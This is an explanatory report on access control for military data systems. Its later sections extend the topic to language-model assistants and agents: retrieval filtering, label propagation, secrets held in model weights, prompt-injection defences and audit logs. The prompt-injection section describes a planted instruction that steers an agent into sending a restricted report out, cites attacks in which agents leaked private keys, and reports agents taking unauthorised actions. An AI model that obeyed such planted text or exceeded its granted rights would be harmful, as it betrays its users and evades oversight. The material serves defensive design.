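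Kenneth Biba worked out integrity rules for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave each object an integrity level based on the damage that sabotaging it could do, just as a secrecy level reflects the damage from disclosure. His example was a database of national transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so everybody should be able to read it. Military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single label cannot express both requirements.

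Biba's strict policy reverses the secrecy rules. Young's *Modeling Integrity* calls it the only one of Biba's policies to have had much lasting influence.

| Protects | A program may read | A program may write |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula) | At or below its own level | At or above its own level |
| Integrity (Biba) | At or above its own level | At or below its own level |

If an engineer used the same label for confidentiality and integrity, a program could read only where L(s) ≥ L(o) and L(s) ≤ L(o), which means only at exactly its own level, and the same would be true of writing. A program at a higher level could not read an unclassified weather forecast. Data therefore needs two labels. Biba thought one assessment could serve for people, because a person trusted not to reveal a secret is unlikely to sabotage it. That is plausible for malice, but it gives little assurance against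 honest mistakes, such as a tired clerk typing the wrong grid reference.

Biba also considered a less strict policy, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read. A route planner that read an unverified civilian report could no longer update the official route. Biba disliked this result because a program could lock itself out of files it needed until it was restarted. The strict policy prevents a program from reading less trusted data at all. This is safe, but on a battlefield it keeps programs from using the newest reports, which are usually unverified. Under both policies, someone has to check a report and raise its level before a fire-control program may act on it.

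Military software needs both label rules and roles because each allows some requests that the other would block. Teixeira's clearance satisfied the level rule, so only his job gave grounds to refuse him access. The captain's job lets her read the informant's report and edit the map, so only the labels give grounds to stop her copying from the report to the map. The software should therefore grant a request only if it passes both checks.

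### Why roles multiply

Now let an army try to put all of this into roles. Say that access depends on the user's echelon (company, brigade, division and so on, 6 in all), function (intelligence, artillery, logistics and others, 8 in all), clearance (4 possibilities) and release group, the set of nations with which the data may be shared (5). Each combination may call for different permissions, so it needs a role of its own:

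6 × 8 × 4 × 5 = 960 roles.

This happens because the grant condition above requires only one active role that carries the permission, so a user with several active roles gets the permissions of all of them. Suppose an administrator tried to keep the number of roles down by giving a supply clerk a "Secret" role and a "logistics" role. The clerk could then read every Secret file and every logistics file, although the administrator meant to show him only the Secret files about logistics. To limit access to files that are both, the administrator has to create a "Secret logistics" role, and then another role for every other combination.

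Attribute-based access control decides each request from properties of the user, the data and the situation. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, wrote the US government's standard account of it, also known as NIST SP 800-162. In the example, administrators maintain 6 + 8 + 4 + 5 = 23 attribute values and describe each soldier with four of them. One rule can then cover all reports:

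A user can read a report if their clearance is at least the report's level, their release group is on its release list, and their function and echelon are among those it is meant for.

If a sixth release group joins the coalition, the role system may need 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 new roles. The attribute system needs one new value and updated release lists for the reports the new group may see.

The 960 is an upper limit, and a real army would leave many combinations empty. Sandhu reports a comparable case from military practice, where four levels and eight categories allowed 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels and the organisation used 21. Even so, somebody has to work out which combinations are in use, and repeat the work after each reorganisation. The comparison also slightly understates the work of using attributes, because the 23 values have no effect without rules, and rules are harder to write than a list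 of roles.

Attribute-based rules can also depend on the time, the user's location or the current threat level, none of which fits easily into a role. Attributes also make it easier to give access to users nobody planned for. When a British officer arrives at an American headquarters, the administrator does not have to give her access to each file individually, provided that her own army supplies attributes the Americans accept and both armies define them the same way.

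The NIST guide acknowledges difficulties with attribute-based access control, but does not claim to weigh it against the alternatives. Organisations write their policies in ordinary language, often using ambiguous terms such as "need to know". An officer can judge whether a colleague needs a file, but software needs a definition, and "same function and same brigade" is a crude one. When two rules conflict, another rule must determine which takes precedence. A system that decides from attributes alone can also grant access without identifying the user, so the guide warns that accountability can be lost unless the system ties each request to a person.

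Attribute-based rules also make it harder to find out who can read a given file, because the answer depends on every user's current attributes and perhaps on the time of day. With roles, an administrator can look up which roles carry the permission and who holds them. For some attribute-based rules, however, a mathematical proof can cover all users at once.

### Labels that travel with the data

Access rules that rely on labels fail if a report loses its label between systems. NATO has two standards for this. STANAG 4774 defines a common format for the label, including its security policy, classification and categories such as release restrictions. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label to data such as a document, message or image. A Polish system can then read the label on a Canadian file without anyone translating it.

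A label alone does not protect a file, because a person who can edit the file could also edit the label. A cryptographic binding makes such a change detectable. The sender's system computes a hash of the data and of each part of the label, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the original, and then signs the hashes with a secret key. The receiving system recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If someone has changed "Secret" to "Unclassified", the check fails, and comparing the hashes shows which part changed. The signature must cover the data as well as the label, or an attacker could copy a valid "Unclassified" label from another file and attach it to a target list. The receiver also has to know whose signature to accept.

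A valid signature shows that a particular sender signed the label and that nobody has altered it since. The sender may still have chosen the wrong label. A signature also does not stop software from ignoring the label, so the sender may also encrypt the data and release the key only to systems that enforce labels.

The Department of Defense is trying to bring labels to its whole network as part of an approach called zero trust, in which the system checks every request, even from users and devices already inside the network. The Department's 2022 strategy organised the work into seven pillars, one of which is data, and gave the armed services until 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, to reach a "target level".

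*Capability 4.1*, the National Security Agency's implementation guidance for the data pillar, begins with an inventory, because an organisation can't label data it doesn't know it has. The organisation then agrees on a vocabulary of labels. Tagging tools follow in Phase One, manual tagging begins in Phase Two, and automated tagging begins in Phase Three. The recommendations are voluntary, and the guidance does not report how far any service has progressed. But the order suggests that busy people will apply many of the labels by hand for some time.

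The guidance also tells organisations to do several things that matter for a shared battlefield data layer. They should preserve labels when data moves between parts of the Department or is transformed by software, and decide in advance what happens when two classification schemes apply to the same item. The recommended review of the inventory at least once a year would find a forgotten database, but it would be far too slow to catch a wrong label on the previous day's drone footage.

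The Army says it wants the same things for NGC2. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that the Army was implementing attribute-based access control and central management of identities and credentials. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, then the Army's senior communications officer, was less definite at a conference in October 2025, about a month after Chiulli's memo. He asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" and how the Army should tag and label its data, which suggests that such control was still an aim. The labelling question matters because if the data layer holds unlabelled records, an attribute rule has nothing to test, and designers must either refuse everyone or admit everyone.

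### Where it breaks

Access rules can expose sensitive data if its label is wrong. NSA's guidance includes an invented case in which somebody marks a sensitive dataset as public. A routine check raises an alert, and staff correct the label and restrict access. Until then, the access rules would have shown the data to anyone who asked, even though they were working correctly. Automated tagging will reduce the labour but not eliminate errors. A tool that was right 99.9% of the time would still mislabel 1,000 of every million records, and an enemy could benefit from the few that were useful. People also often classify reports too highly, since officers seldom get into trouble for it, and GAO has found that excessive classification hinders sharing. Strict enforcement makes this habit more harmful, because colleagues can no longer get round an unnecessary restriction by phoning someone to forward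 the file.

Items that are harmless alone can be secret in combination. An enemy learns little from one fuel delivery to one battalion, but a week of deliveries across a division may show where the attack will start. The label scheme can't express this because it gives a combination the lowest label that dominates all the parts, so any number of Unclassified items combined are still Unclassified. A commander can give the whole collection a higher label than its parts, but then a clerk who needs to see all of today's deliveries needs a higher clearance. Access decisions can also depend on what the user has already seen. Sandhu describes a commercial example, the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has read one company's secrets may not then read a competitor's. A military version might cap the number of units whose deliveries one clerk can open in a day. That would slow an insider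 down, though two insiders could still pool what they had read.

NGC2's common data layer makes such combinations easy to query, and a language model that summarises forty reports makes them easier still.

*Revoking rights on a device that is cut off.* Revoking a right is not simple even on a connected system. Under the 2001 proposal by Ferraiolo and colleagues, when an administrator removes a role from a user whose session is still open, the system may wait for the session to end, force it to end or drop only that role. The proposal leaves the choice to whoever builds the system. Waiting is a poor option if the role was removed because the user has defected.

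A revocation order cannot reach a tablet with no radio contact, so the tablet keeps granting access to a captured sergeant's account. The standard remedy is to make permissions expire after a fixed period T and renew them each time the tablet makes contact. If headquarters revokes an account just after the last contact, the account keeps working on that tablet for nearly T, but never longer. If T is 24 hours, an enemy may have a day with the captured tablet, but if T is one hour, a company that loses contact for an afternoon can lose its map during a fight.

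A sensible design varies the expiry time T by kind of data. Terrain and friendly positions might stay available for three days, because losing access to them could get soldiers killed and their value to an enemy fades quickly. Informant reports might expire after an hour, or never reach the tablet at all. A captor who can set the tablet's clock back can keep permissions from expiring, so the clock and the stored keys need hardware protection. Expiry cannot protect information that somebody has already read or photographed.

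When contact returns, the tablet may hold edits made under the sergeant's account after headquarters revoked it, including enemy positions that the enemy typed in. The data layer should refuse or quarantine these edits rather than merge them, which requires reliable timestamps for both the edits and the revocation.

*Emergency overrides.* Refusing access can be dangerous. A medic may need a casualty's record that belongs to another unit, or a lieutenant may have to take over when the captain is dead and nobody can reach an administrator. Many hospital systems let a doctor override a refusal by stating a reason, which is logged for later review. A military version would need a time limit and a list of things that no override can open, such as the identities of informants. Someone would also have to read the log, and red-team tests of weapon systems between 2012 and 2017 showed that often nobody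 does. If overrides become routine, soldiers will click through them as they do other warnings.

Attribute rules offer a neater solution. A rule could widen access automatically when the threat level rises, but an enemy who understood the rule could trigger it by staging a convincing alarm.

Users who have to type long passwords in combat gloves tend to share accounts or never log out, and both habits undermine later access decisions. The Army's single login removes the reason for those habits, and roles can limit what an enemy gains by capturing a logged-in tablet. For example, the single login could activate only the roles needed to see the map and send messages. To approve a strike or open an intelligence report, the soldier would then have to activate a separate role with a quick second check that works in gloves, such as a card tap.

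## Access control when a language model answers or acts for the user

The rules described so far govern whether a person may open a record. Suppose the intelligence captain asks a language-model assistant what her division knows about the enemy rocket battery. The assistant searches the data layer for her, reads twenty reports and writes an unlabelled paragraph. If the assistant is an agent, it may then send the paragraph to someone. Ordinary access control can check each of the twenty reads, but it has no rule for the paragraph and cannot verify that the captain wanted the message sent.

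### Filtering before or after the model reads

Most assistants that answer from an organisation's own files use retrieval. Software cuts each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the model's input.

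A careless design gives the search service one account that can read every document, because the service has to work for everyone. A supply clerk could then learn from the assistant what the data layer would have blocked him from reading. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company with government clients, told Fortune (2026) that when an assistant has access to all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." He gave the example of an analyst on Iraq, who should not see secret sources' reports on Chinese military technology. Anderson's 1972 principle that a service acting for a user should have only that user's rights applies here, so the search has to run under the clerk's identity.

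According to *Permit* (2026), a paper on controlling what models generate, developers often enforce access control either by filtering the retrieved documents or by removing sensitive fields from the finished answer.

Filtering a model's answers still leaks secrets, because the model has already used them to write the answer. Suppose an informant reports an ambush on the northern road, and a clerk who is not allowed to see the report asks which road his convoy should take. The model reads the report and recommends the southern road. A filter that searches for secret text lets the answer through because it contains no name or phrase from the report. But the clerk can now guess that something is wrong in the north, and an enemy who has his password can guess that there was an informant. If the filter blocks the answer instead, the clerk can ask about each road in turn and note which question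 gets no reply. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, argues more generally that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has been given the material.

A model cannot reveal, even indirectly, a report it never received, so filtering before the model reads is much safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to do this. Developers can store access labels with each passage, so that the search skips whatever the user may not see. This works while the labels are right, but the software may have to update every passage when the access policy changes. Developers can also keep a separate index for each group. This strongly protects the most sensitive material, but the number of indexes multiplies with every combination of rights, much as the number of roles does. Or they can let the search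 return everything and remove the forbidden passages just before the model receives them. The comparison rates this method insufficient alone because it relies on a single filter. The paper's worked example stores labels in the index, adds a second filter after the search, and keeps the restricted class in a separate index. Informant reports would belong in such an index.

These controls depend on correct labels, and software that has to guess the labels does badly. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, cites a test of filters for confidential company material. When users left the project's name out of their questions, the filters' recall fell to 74.35%, meaning they caught that share of the cases they should have caught. An attacker could easily leave out the name. The survey also reports that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5% to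 10% of the labels are wrong.

Filtering early can also lead the assistant to give unsafe advice. The clerk's assistant never saw the ambush report, so it may recommend the northern road. Intelligence staff can prevent this by issuing a warning he is allowed to read, such as a notice that the road is closed, without saying how they know. They already sanitise reports this way by hand, and will probably have to do more of it once soldiers start asking assistants for routes.

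### The label on an answer

If the search respects the captain's rights, she may read the answer. Its label matters when she saves it, shows it to a Dutch liaison officer or pastes it into an order. Nobody can reliably say which of the twenty reports shaped a given sentence, so the safe course is to extend the rule for combined data to the answer, which then takes the strictest combination of the labels of everything the model read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper, build their system on this rule. For a military label, write *l* for the secrecy level and *R* for the set of nations that may read the data. Two inputs then combine as

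(*l*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*l*₂, *R*₂) = (max(*l*₁, *l*₂), *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

Suppose the model reads a report marked SECRET for the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and another marked CONFIDENTIAL for NATO. An answer that draws on both takes the higher level, SECRET, and is restricted to the countries in both groups, which are the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. An Australian officer could read the first report and a Dutch officer the second, but neither may read the answer.

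The label gets stricter with each new input, as the table shows for a single conversation.

| Next input | Its label | Label of the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Supply summary | CONFIDENTIAL, NATO | CONFIDENTIAL, NATO |
| Drone report | SECRET, Five Eyes | SECRET, US, UK and Canada |
| Informant's report | TOP SECRET, US only | TOP SECRET, US only |
| Weather forecast | UNCLASSIFIED, everyone | TOP SECRET, US only |

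Adding inputs can't lower a maximum or enlarge an intersection, so the rule never loosens a label. The captain always remains a permitted reader because the search supplied only passages she may see, but her colleagues gradually lose access.

If an answer takes the highest classification of the passages it uses, a small share of SECRET passages can make most answers SECRET. When 5% of the passages in the data layer are SECRET and the rest are lower, an answer based on 20 passages drawn at random has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of including at least one SECRET passage. With 40 passages, the chance is 87%. If a user saves the answer as a SECRET document, later answers that draw on it also become SECRET. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point "label explosion", in which every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. This would worsen over-classification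 in the armed forces.

One remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested a method of this kind against seven others. The method removed the largest share of unnecessary labels, although its lead over one of the other methods was not statistically significant. It also kept the labels on almost all the test cases that involved an attack. That may be good enough for an office, but in military use one wrongly dropped label could expose an informant.

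Costa and colleagues describe a more cautious method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It picks out the inputs that seem to have affected the model's first answer, discards that answer and has the model write another from those inputs alone. The lower label is then much better justified, because the model wrote the new answer without seeing the other inputs. The secret inputs now affect the answer only through the choice of which inputs to keep.

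Otherwise a person has to approve the release, as with any sanitised report. Software can show that person which inputs raised the label. Information also needs to be checked before it appears on a screen, because a visiting ally may be looking. *SPA* (2026) describes a design for assistants that keep information from one query to the next. The software checks each item against a policy for the display before showing it, and one forbidden item does not cancel the rest of the task.

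### Secrets in the weights

Retrieval keeps secrets in documents, each of which can have its own label, whereas training on those documents can store the secrets in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. The model can memorize some passages, especially distinctive or repeated ones, and reproduce them word for word, so a user who types the opening of a report may get the rest.

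The Department of Defense has been discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cites MIT Technology Review. Until now, models could read classified data but not be trained on it. The Department would own the data, company staff would need clearances, and testing would begin with unclassified material.

The combination rule applies to training as it does to answers. A model trained on SECRET Five Eyes reports and CONFIDENTIAL NATO reports is SECRET and releasable only to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and a single TOP SECRET report in the training set raises the label of the whole model. An army then has to guard every copy of the weights, and every device that holds one, as it would guard the reports. Training also makes information harder to remove. If an informant is in danger and his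 handlers delete his reports from the data layer, searches will no longer find them, but a model trained on them keeps information from them until somebody retrains or replaces it.

Need to know is the hardest principle to enforce, because all of a model's users share the same weights. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that limiting the information in a prompt does not remove knowledge from the model, and that a separate model for each user would cost too much. Researchers have tried several compromises.

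The army can train a separate model for each secrecy level. The clerk's model then learns only from material he may read, so no question can extract the rest from it. Four secrecy levels need four models, and the five release groups from the earlier example raise the number to 20, before counting any need-to-know categories. The army has to train, test and update each one.

Developers can train a shared base model on material everyone may see, then train a small add-on for each clearance on the restricted data. In the most common technique, low-rank adaptation, the add-on changes a large weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, *W* holds 16.8 million numbers and the add-on about 131,000, or 1/128 as many. An army could therefore store many more add-ons than full models. *Role-Aware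 Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that links each access level to its own add-on and combines the add-ons when a question arrives.

The component that chooses the add-on then controls access. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), each request carries a secret key, and a small trained network uses the key to select one add-on. The trained network seems an unnecessary risk, because a plain program could look up the add-on from the user's clearance, and engineers could check that program completely. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues more generally that distributing add-ons securely becomes impractical as models and access tiers grow, and that combining them on the server adds complexity.

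A single model can be trained on all the data and also trained to refuse users according to their role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested this idea on models that turn questions into database queries, with a set of permissions for each role. It compared stating the rules in the prompt, adding a separate verification step, and training the model on examples. Verification made the refusals more accurate. But models that leaked less information across roles also tended to refuse legitimate questions.

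*ARBITER* (2025) tested a related approach, in which a locally run language model helps to enforce roles while the system retrieves documents and writes answers. The system enforced access correctly 85% of the time on an artificial set of roles and documents. Some of the errors would be needless refusals, but a patient user can keep rephrasing a question until the system wrongly grants access.

The options also differ in what an enemy gets by capturing a device.

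| Approach | What keeps the clerk from the secret | What a captor gets from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One model per level | His model never learned it | Material at that model's level and below |
| Add-on per clearance | The server loads only his add-ons | Material in the base model and any add-ons on the device |
| Refusal by role | The model's trained habit of refusing | Potentially everything, since he can retrain the model to stop refusing |

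An army that wants a single assistant would therefore do best to train it on doctrine, vocabulary and report formats that all its users may see, and to supply secret information through retrieval.

### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as data. The injection is indirect when the attacker's instructions arrive in that data rather than from the user.

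Suppose the captain asks her agent to summarise the day's captured documents and send the summary to the brigade's intelligence officer. One of the documents contains an instruction, in small print, for any AI system to fetch the latest report on the rocket battery and send it to another address. The captain is allowed to read that report and to send messages, so an agent working with her rights can do both and pass every access check.

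Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into acting for them. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, list recent attacks on civilian agents. In one, text in a software project led a coding assistant to send out its user's private keys for logging in to servers. In another, attackers steered assistants through calendar invitations. Several such attacks needed no software flaw and relied only on permissions that users had properly granted.

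The captain's agent resembles the malicious program that copies an informant's report onto the brigade map. The Bell–LaPadula rules bind such a program whoever wrote it, so they also bind an agent that obeys the enemy. They apply even when the agent is not under attack. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, reports that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, about half of which affected an outside party.

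Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions and use filters to detect them. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't guarantee protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat a combination of two such defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease.

### Checking each action outside the model

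A stronger approach assumes that a planted order may fool the model and limits what the model can then do. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. For the captain's request, a planning model that has seen only her words would write a short program:

1. Read today's captured documents and store them as *docs*.
2. Have an isolated model summarise *docs* and store the result as *summary*.
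3. Send *summary* to the brigade's intelligence officer.

The isolated model reads the enemy's text but has no tools, so it cannot send anything. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps, tracks which values came from which sources and checks a policy before each tool call. The planted order never reaches the planner, so it cannot add a fourth step or change the address in the third. The order can still spoil the summary, as in Costa and colleagues' example of an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty one.

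CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the agent finds along the way, so it struggles with a request such as "if any document mentions an attack tonight, warn the artillery". FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planner works step by step, but the software replaces untrusted text with a named placeholder, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner has to open the placeholder, the software from then on treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and blocks many later actions.

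Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the call and its contents against two basic policies, which it applies separately or together depending on the tool:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if it rests on trusted data.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents (recipients ⊆ readers).

The check on readers limits the damage from prompt injection, because a fooled agent can send a report only to people who were already allowed to read it. It does not prevent the injection itself.

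FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through safely. The planner can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any document mentions an attack, and read only the answer. One bit is too small to hold a planted instruction, although the enemy can still make the answer false. Repeated answers can also leak secret data. Twenty of them distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to pick out one grid square in a large region. A policy that releases single bits about secret data therefore needs to count them.

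### What the tests found

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging application Slack. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, and testers plant malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. The figures below come from separate tests with different models, so they can be compared only roughly.

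| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 0, against 152 without protection | 41–59% depending on the setting, against 70–99% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Kairos | 2.7%, against 47.0% without protection | 85%, against 83% |

The CaMeL figures may understate what CaMeL can do, because they come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing system and ran CaMeL through an adapter. The SecureClaw system completed 59 of the 97 tasks but, unlike CaMeL, let some attacks through.

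Costa and colleagues judged the remaining successful attacks on FIDES to be false alarms by the benchmark, which, for example, scored an attack as successful although a policy had blocked the action. Many of the lost tasks failed because of the policy itself. Some banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a defence against injection forbids. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the placeholders better and raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

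Their test also made labelling easier than it would be in military use. They marked as untrusted every kind of data field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the defence was set up in advance for the places the attacks would come from. An enemy would look for a source that the army trusts, such as messages from a captured sergeant's account. Signed labels help against forged messages, but not against messages sent from that account while it is still valid.

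The standard test attacks may also be getting outdated. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), models running in CaMeL and in a newer design resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with the policy checks switched off, so those attacks could not show whether the checks worked. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that a newer kind of attack, which plants data instead of instructions, beat CaMeL's normal mode 23.1% of the time. In that paper, only a strict mode, which also tracks how data indirectly influences the agent's choices, stopped every attempt.

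CaMeL and FIDES need a specially built agent and check only the tool calls it declares, so they miss the actions of any script the agent writes and runs. Kairos instead runs an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and puts the monitor at the machine's edge, where every file change and network request has to pass, whatever produced it. This comes closer to Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access. The monitoring adds about two milliseconds to each operation.

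The monitor can release an action, refuse it or hold it. Hempel and colleagues illustrate the hold with an online guide that leads an agent to install a small script in a software project. Legitimate guides do this too, so the monitor holds the action and lets the agent continue with a private copy of the files. When the script tries to send the user's secret key to an outsider, the monitor refuses the request and discards the script. Without the hold option, Kairos stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

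By default, another language model judges the held actions, and planted text can fool that model too. It can rule only on actions that the written policy leaves open. The tracking also assumes that the agent does not disguise data, for instance by encoding a report before sending it. If the agent does, only the monitor's control over what leaves the machine still works. Even at a success rate of 2.7%, about 27 in 1,000 attempts succeed, and an enemy can plant 1,000 documents. Holding also works best for actions that someone can undo. The monitor can discard a changed file, but a fire order needs a decision before it is sent.

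Battlefield staff work is less predictable than routine tasks such as booking a hotel. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks change while they are under way and include helpful instructions from third parties. In war, a warning from a neighbouring unit would be one such instruction. Hempel and colleagues found that agents completed almost no work on open-ended tasks when their defences fixed the plan in advance.

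Some recent designs try to keep a task going when the policy blocks a step. *APPA* (2026) combines labels by the same rule, keeping only the shared readers and the lowest trust level, and uses isolated branches so that work can continue under the policy after a blocked step. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, shows the planner the policies in advance so that the planner can avoid steps they would block. It can also ask a person to endorse data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

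The number of approvals a person would have to give is a measure of how much supervision each design needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. Fewer requests matter because people who see too many stop reading them, as operators did with the intrusion detector that always showed "red". But the comparison assumes that a person always spots an attack when asked. If a tired officer endorses a captured document that contains the enemy's instructions, the system will treat those instructions as trusted.

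### An agent's own rights

The cheapest protection is to give the agent fewer rights than its user. A sensible design would allow it only what the user, the agent program and the task all permit:

rights(agent) = rights(user) ∩ rights(program) ∩ rights(task).

To summarize the captured documents, the captain's agent would be able to read those documents and message one officer for half an hour. It could not open the rocket battery report, even if the small print fooled it. Deciding what a task needs is difficult. An agent investigating a vague question may need almost anything its user can see, and then the formula removes few permissions. Whoever sets the task's limits also has to do so before the agent reads any untrusted text, or the enemy's text may influence those limits.

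Delegation can also defeat separation of duty. If an officer nominates a target and her agent approves it under its own account, the software may count them as two parties. The agent's identity has to include the person it acts for, and the rule against one person doing both jobs has to treat the officer and her agent as one party.

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems with the NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in the 30-page guidance and notes its attention to critical infrastructure and defence. The recommendations are not legally binding. *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), from the Greek news site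 InfoCom, reports that the agencies want every agent to have a cryptographically verified identity, short-lived credentials and encrypted communications, and want a person to approve high-impact actions. They also call for a central decision on each action an agent takes.

Their advice on where to use agents is harder for armed forces to follow. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, organisations should not give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and should ideally use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few tasks on a classified battlefield network are both. Formatting supply returns might be, but drafting a fire plan would not.

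NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, so the model should not judge its own permissions. NIST's staff write that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledge that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

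According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project behind the principles does not currently aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later phases may. A coalition headquarters will face a version of this problem early. When an ally's agent requests a report from the American data layer, the Americans will have to decide how far to trust the labels the agent reports for everything it has already read.

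## Audit logs of what users and models do

Even if the American data layer cannot check the labels that an ally's agent supplies, it can record what the agent requested, what it received and which officer it was working for. The record will help an investigator only if it is detailed enough, nobody can change it unnoticed and somebody reads it.

### What an entry contains

Most US government systems take their logging requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, control AU-3 requires every log entry to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or files involved. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* lists NIST's examples of suitable details, such as time stamps, network addresses, user identifiers and filenames.

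FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, gives the text of two related controls. AU-12 requires a system to be able to generate log entries on whichever components the organisation chooses. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. NIST lets each organisation choose the actions, and FedRAMP's minimum includes adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Approval matters most in targeting. Because AU-10 covers processes, it also applies to an agent acting for a user.

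The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets security requirements for classified networks. Its Instruction 1253 draws its requirements from the same NIST catalogue. The committee's directive on insider threats, CNSSD 504, goes further, requiring agencies to be able to capture keystrokes, screens and message content on classified networks and to link this data to a particular user.

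These rules suit a person opening a file better than they suit a model. If the intelligence captain asks an assistant about the rocket battery, the six items record that her account queried the assistant at 05:10 and that the query succeeded, but not necessarily which version of the model answered, which reports it read or what it told her.

This invented entry fills in the missing parts. A drone photographs a treeline at dawn, and an image detector on a brigade server marks a rocket launcher under the trees. A software agent working for a lieutenant fetches two related documents and shows her the suggestion, which she rejects.

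| Field | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Target suggestion rejected (answers entry 48,190) | AU-3 |
| Time | Displayed 05:12:07, decided 05:12:49 | AU-3 |
| Place | Brigade server 3, tablet 88 | AU-3 |
| Source | Image detector, using drone 7's camera | AU-3 |
| Outcome | No strike request sent | AU-3 |
| Identities | User 5127, active role "target nominator" | AU-3 |
| Model version | Detector 4.2, hash of its weights, reporting threshold 0.80 | Added for models |
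| Input | Frame 20,114: hash and storage location | Added for models |
| Documents retrieved | Patrol report 311, version 2 (SECRET, NATO); photograph 96 (SECRET, US only) | Added for models |
| Output | "Rocket launcher", grid reference, marked area of the frame | Added for models |
| Confidence | 0.87 | Added for models |
| Display | Frame, name and score shown; photograph 96 opened, report 311 not opened | Added for models |
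| Human decision | Rejected: "Farm trailer, same place in yesterday's photo" | Added for models |
| Acting for | Agent 12 fetched the documents for user 5127 under a task that expired at 06:00 | Added for models |
| Label of this entry | SECRET, US only | Combination rule |

A version name is not enough to identify a model, because a supplier could change the weights or the threshold without changing the name. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Comparing the hash of the weights from one day to the next is an easy way to notice a change to them, but it works only if the Army holds the weights. When the model runs on a supplier's own servers, the log can record only the version the supplier reports.

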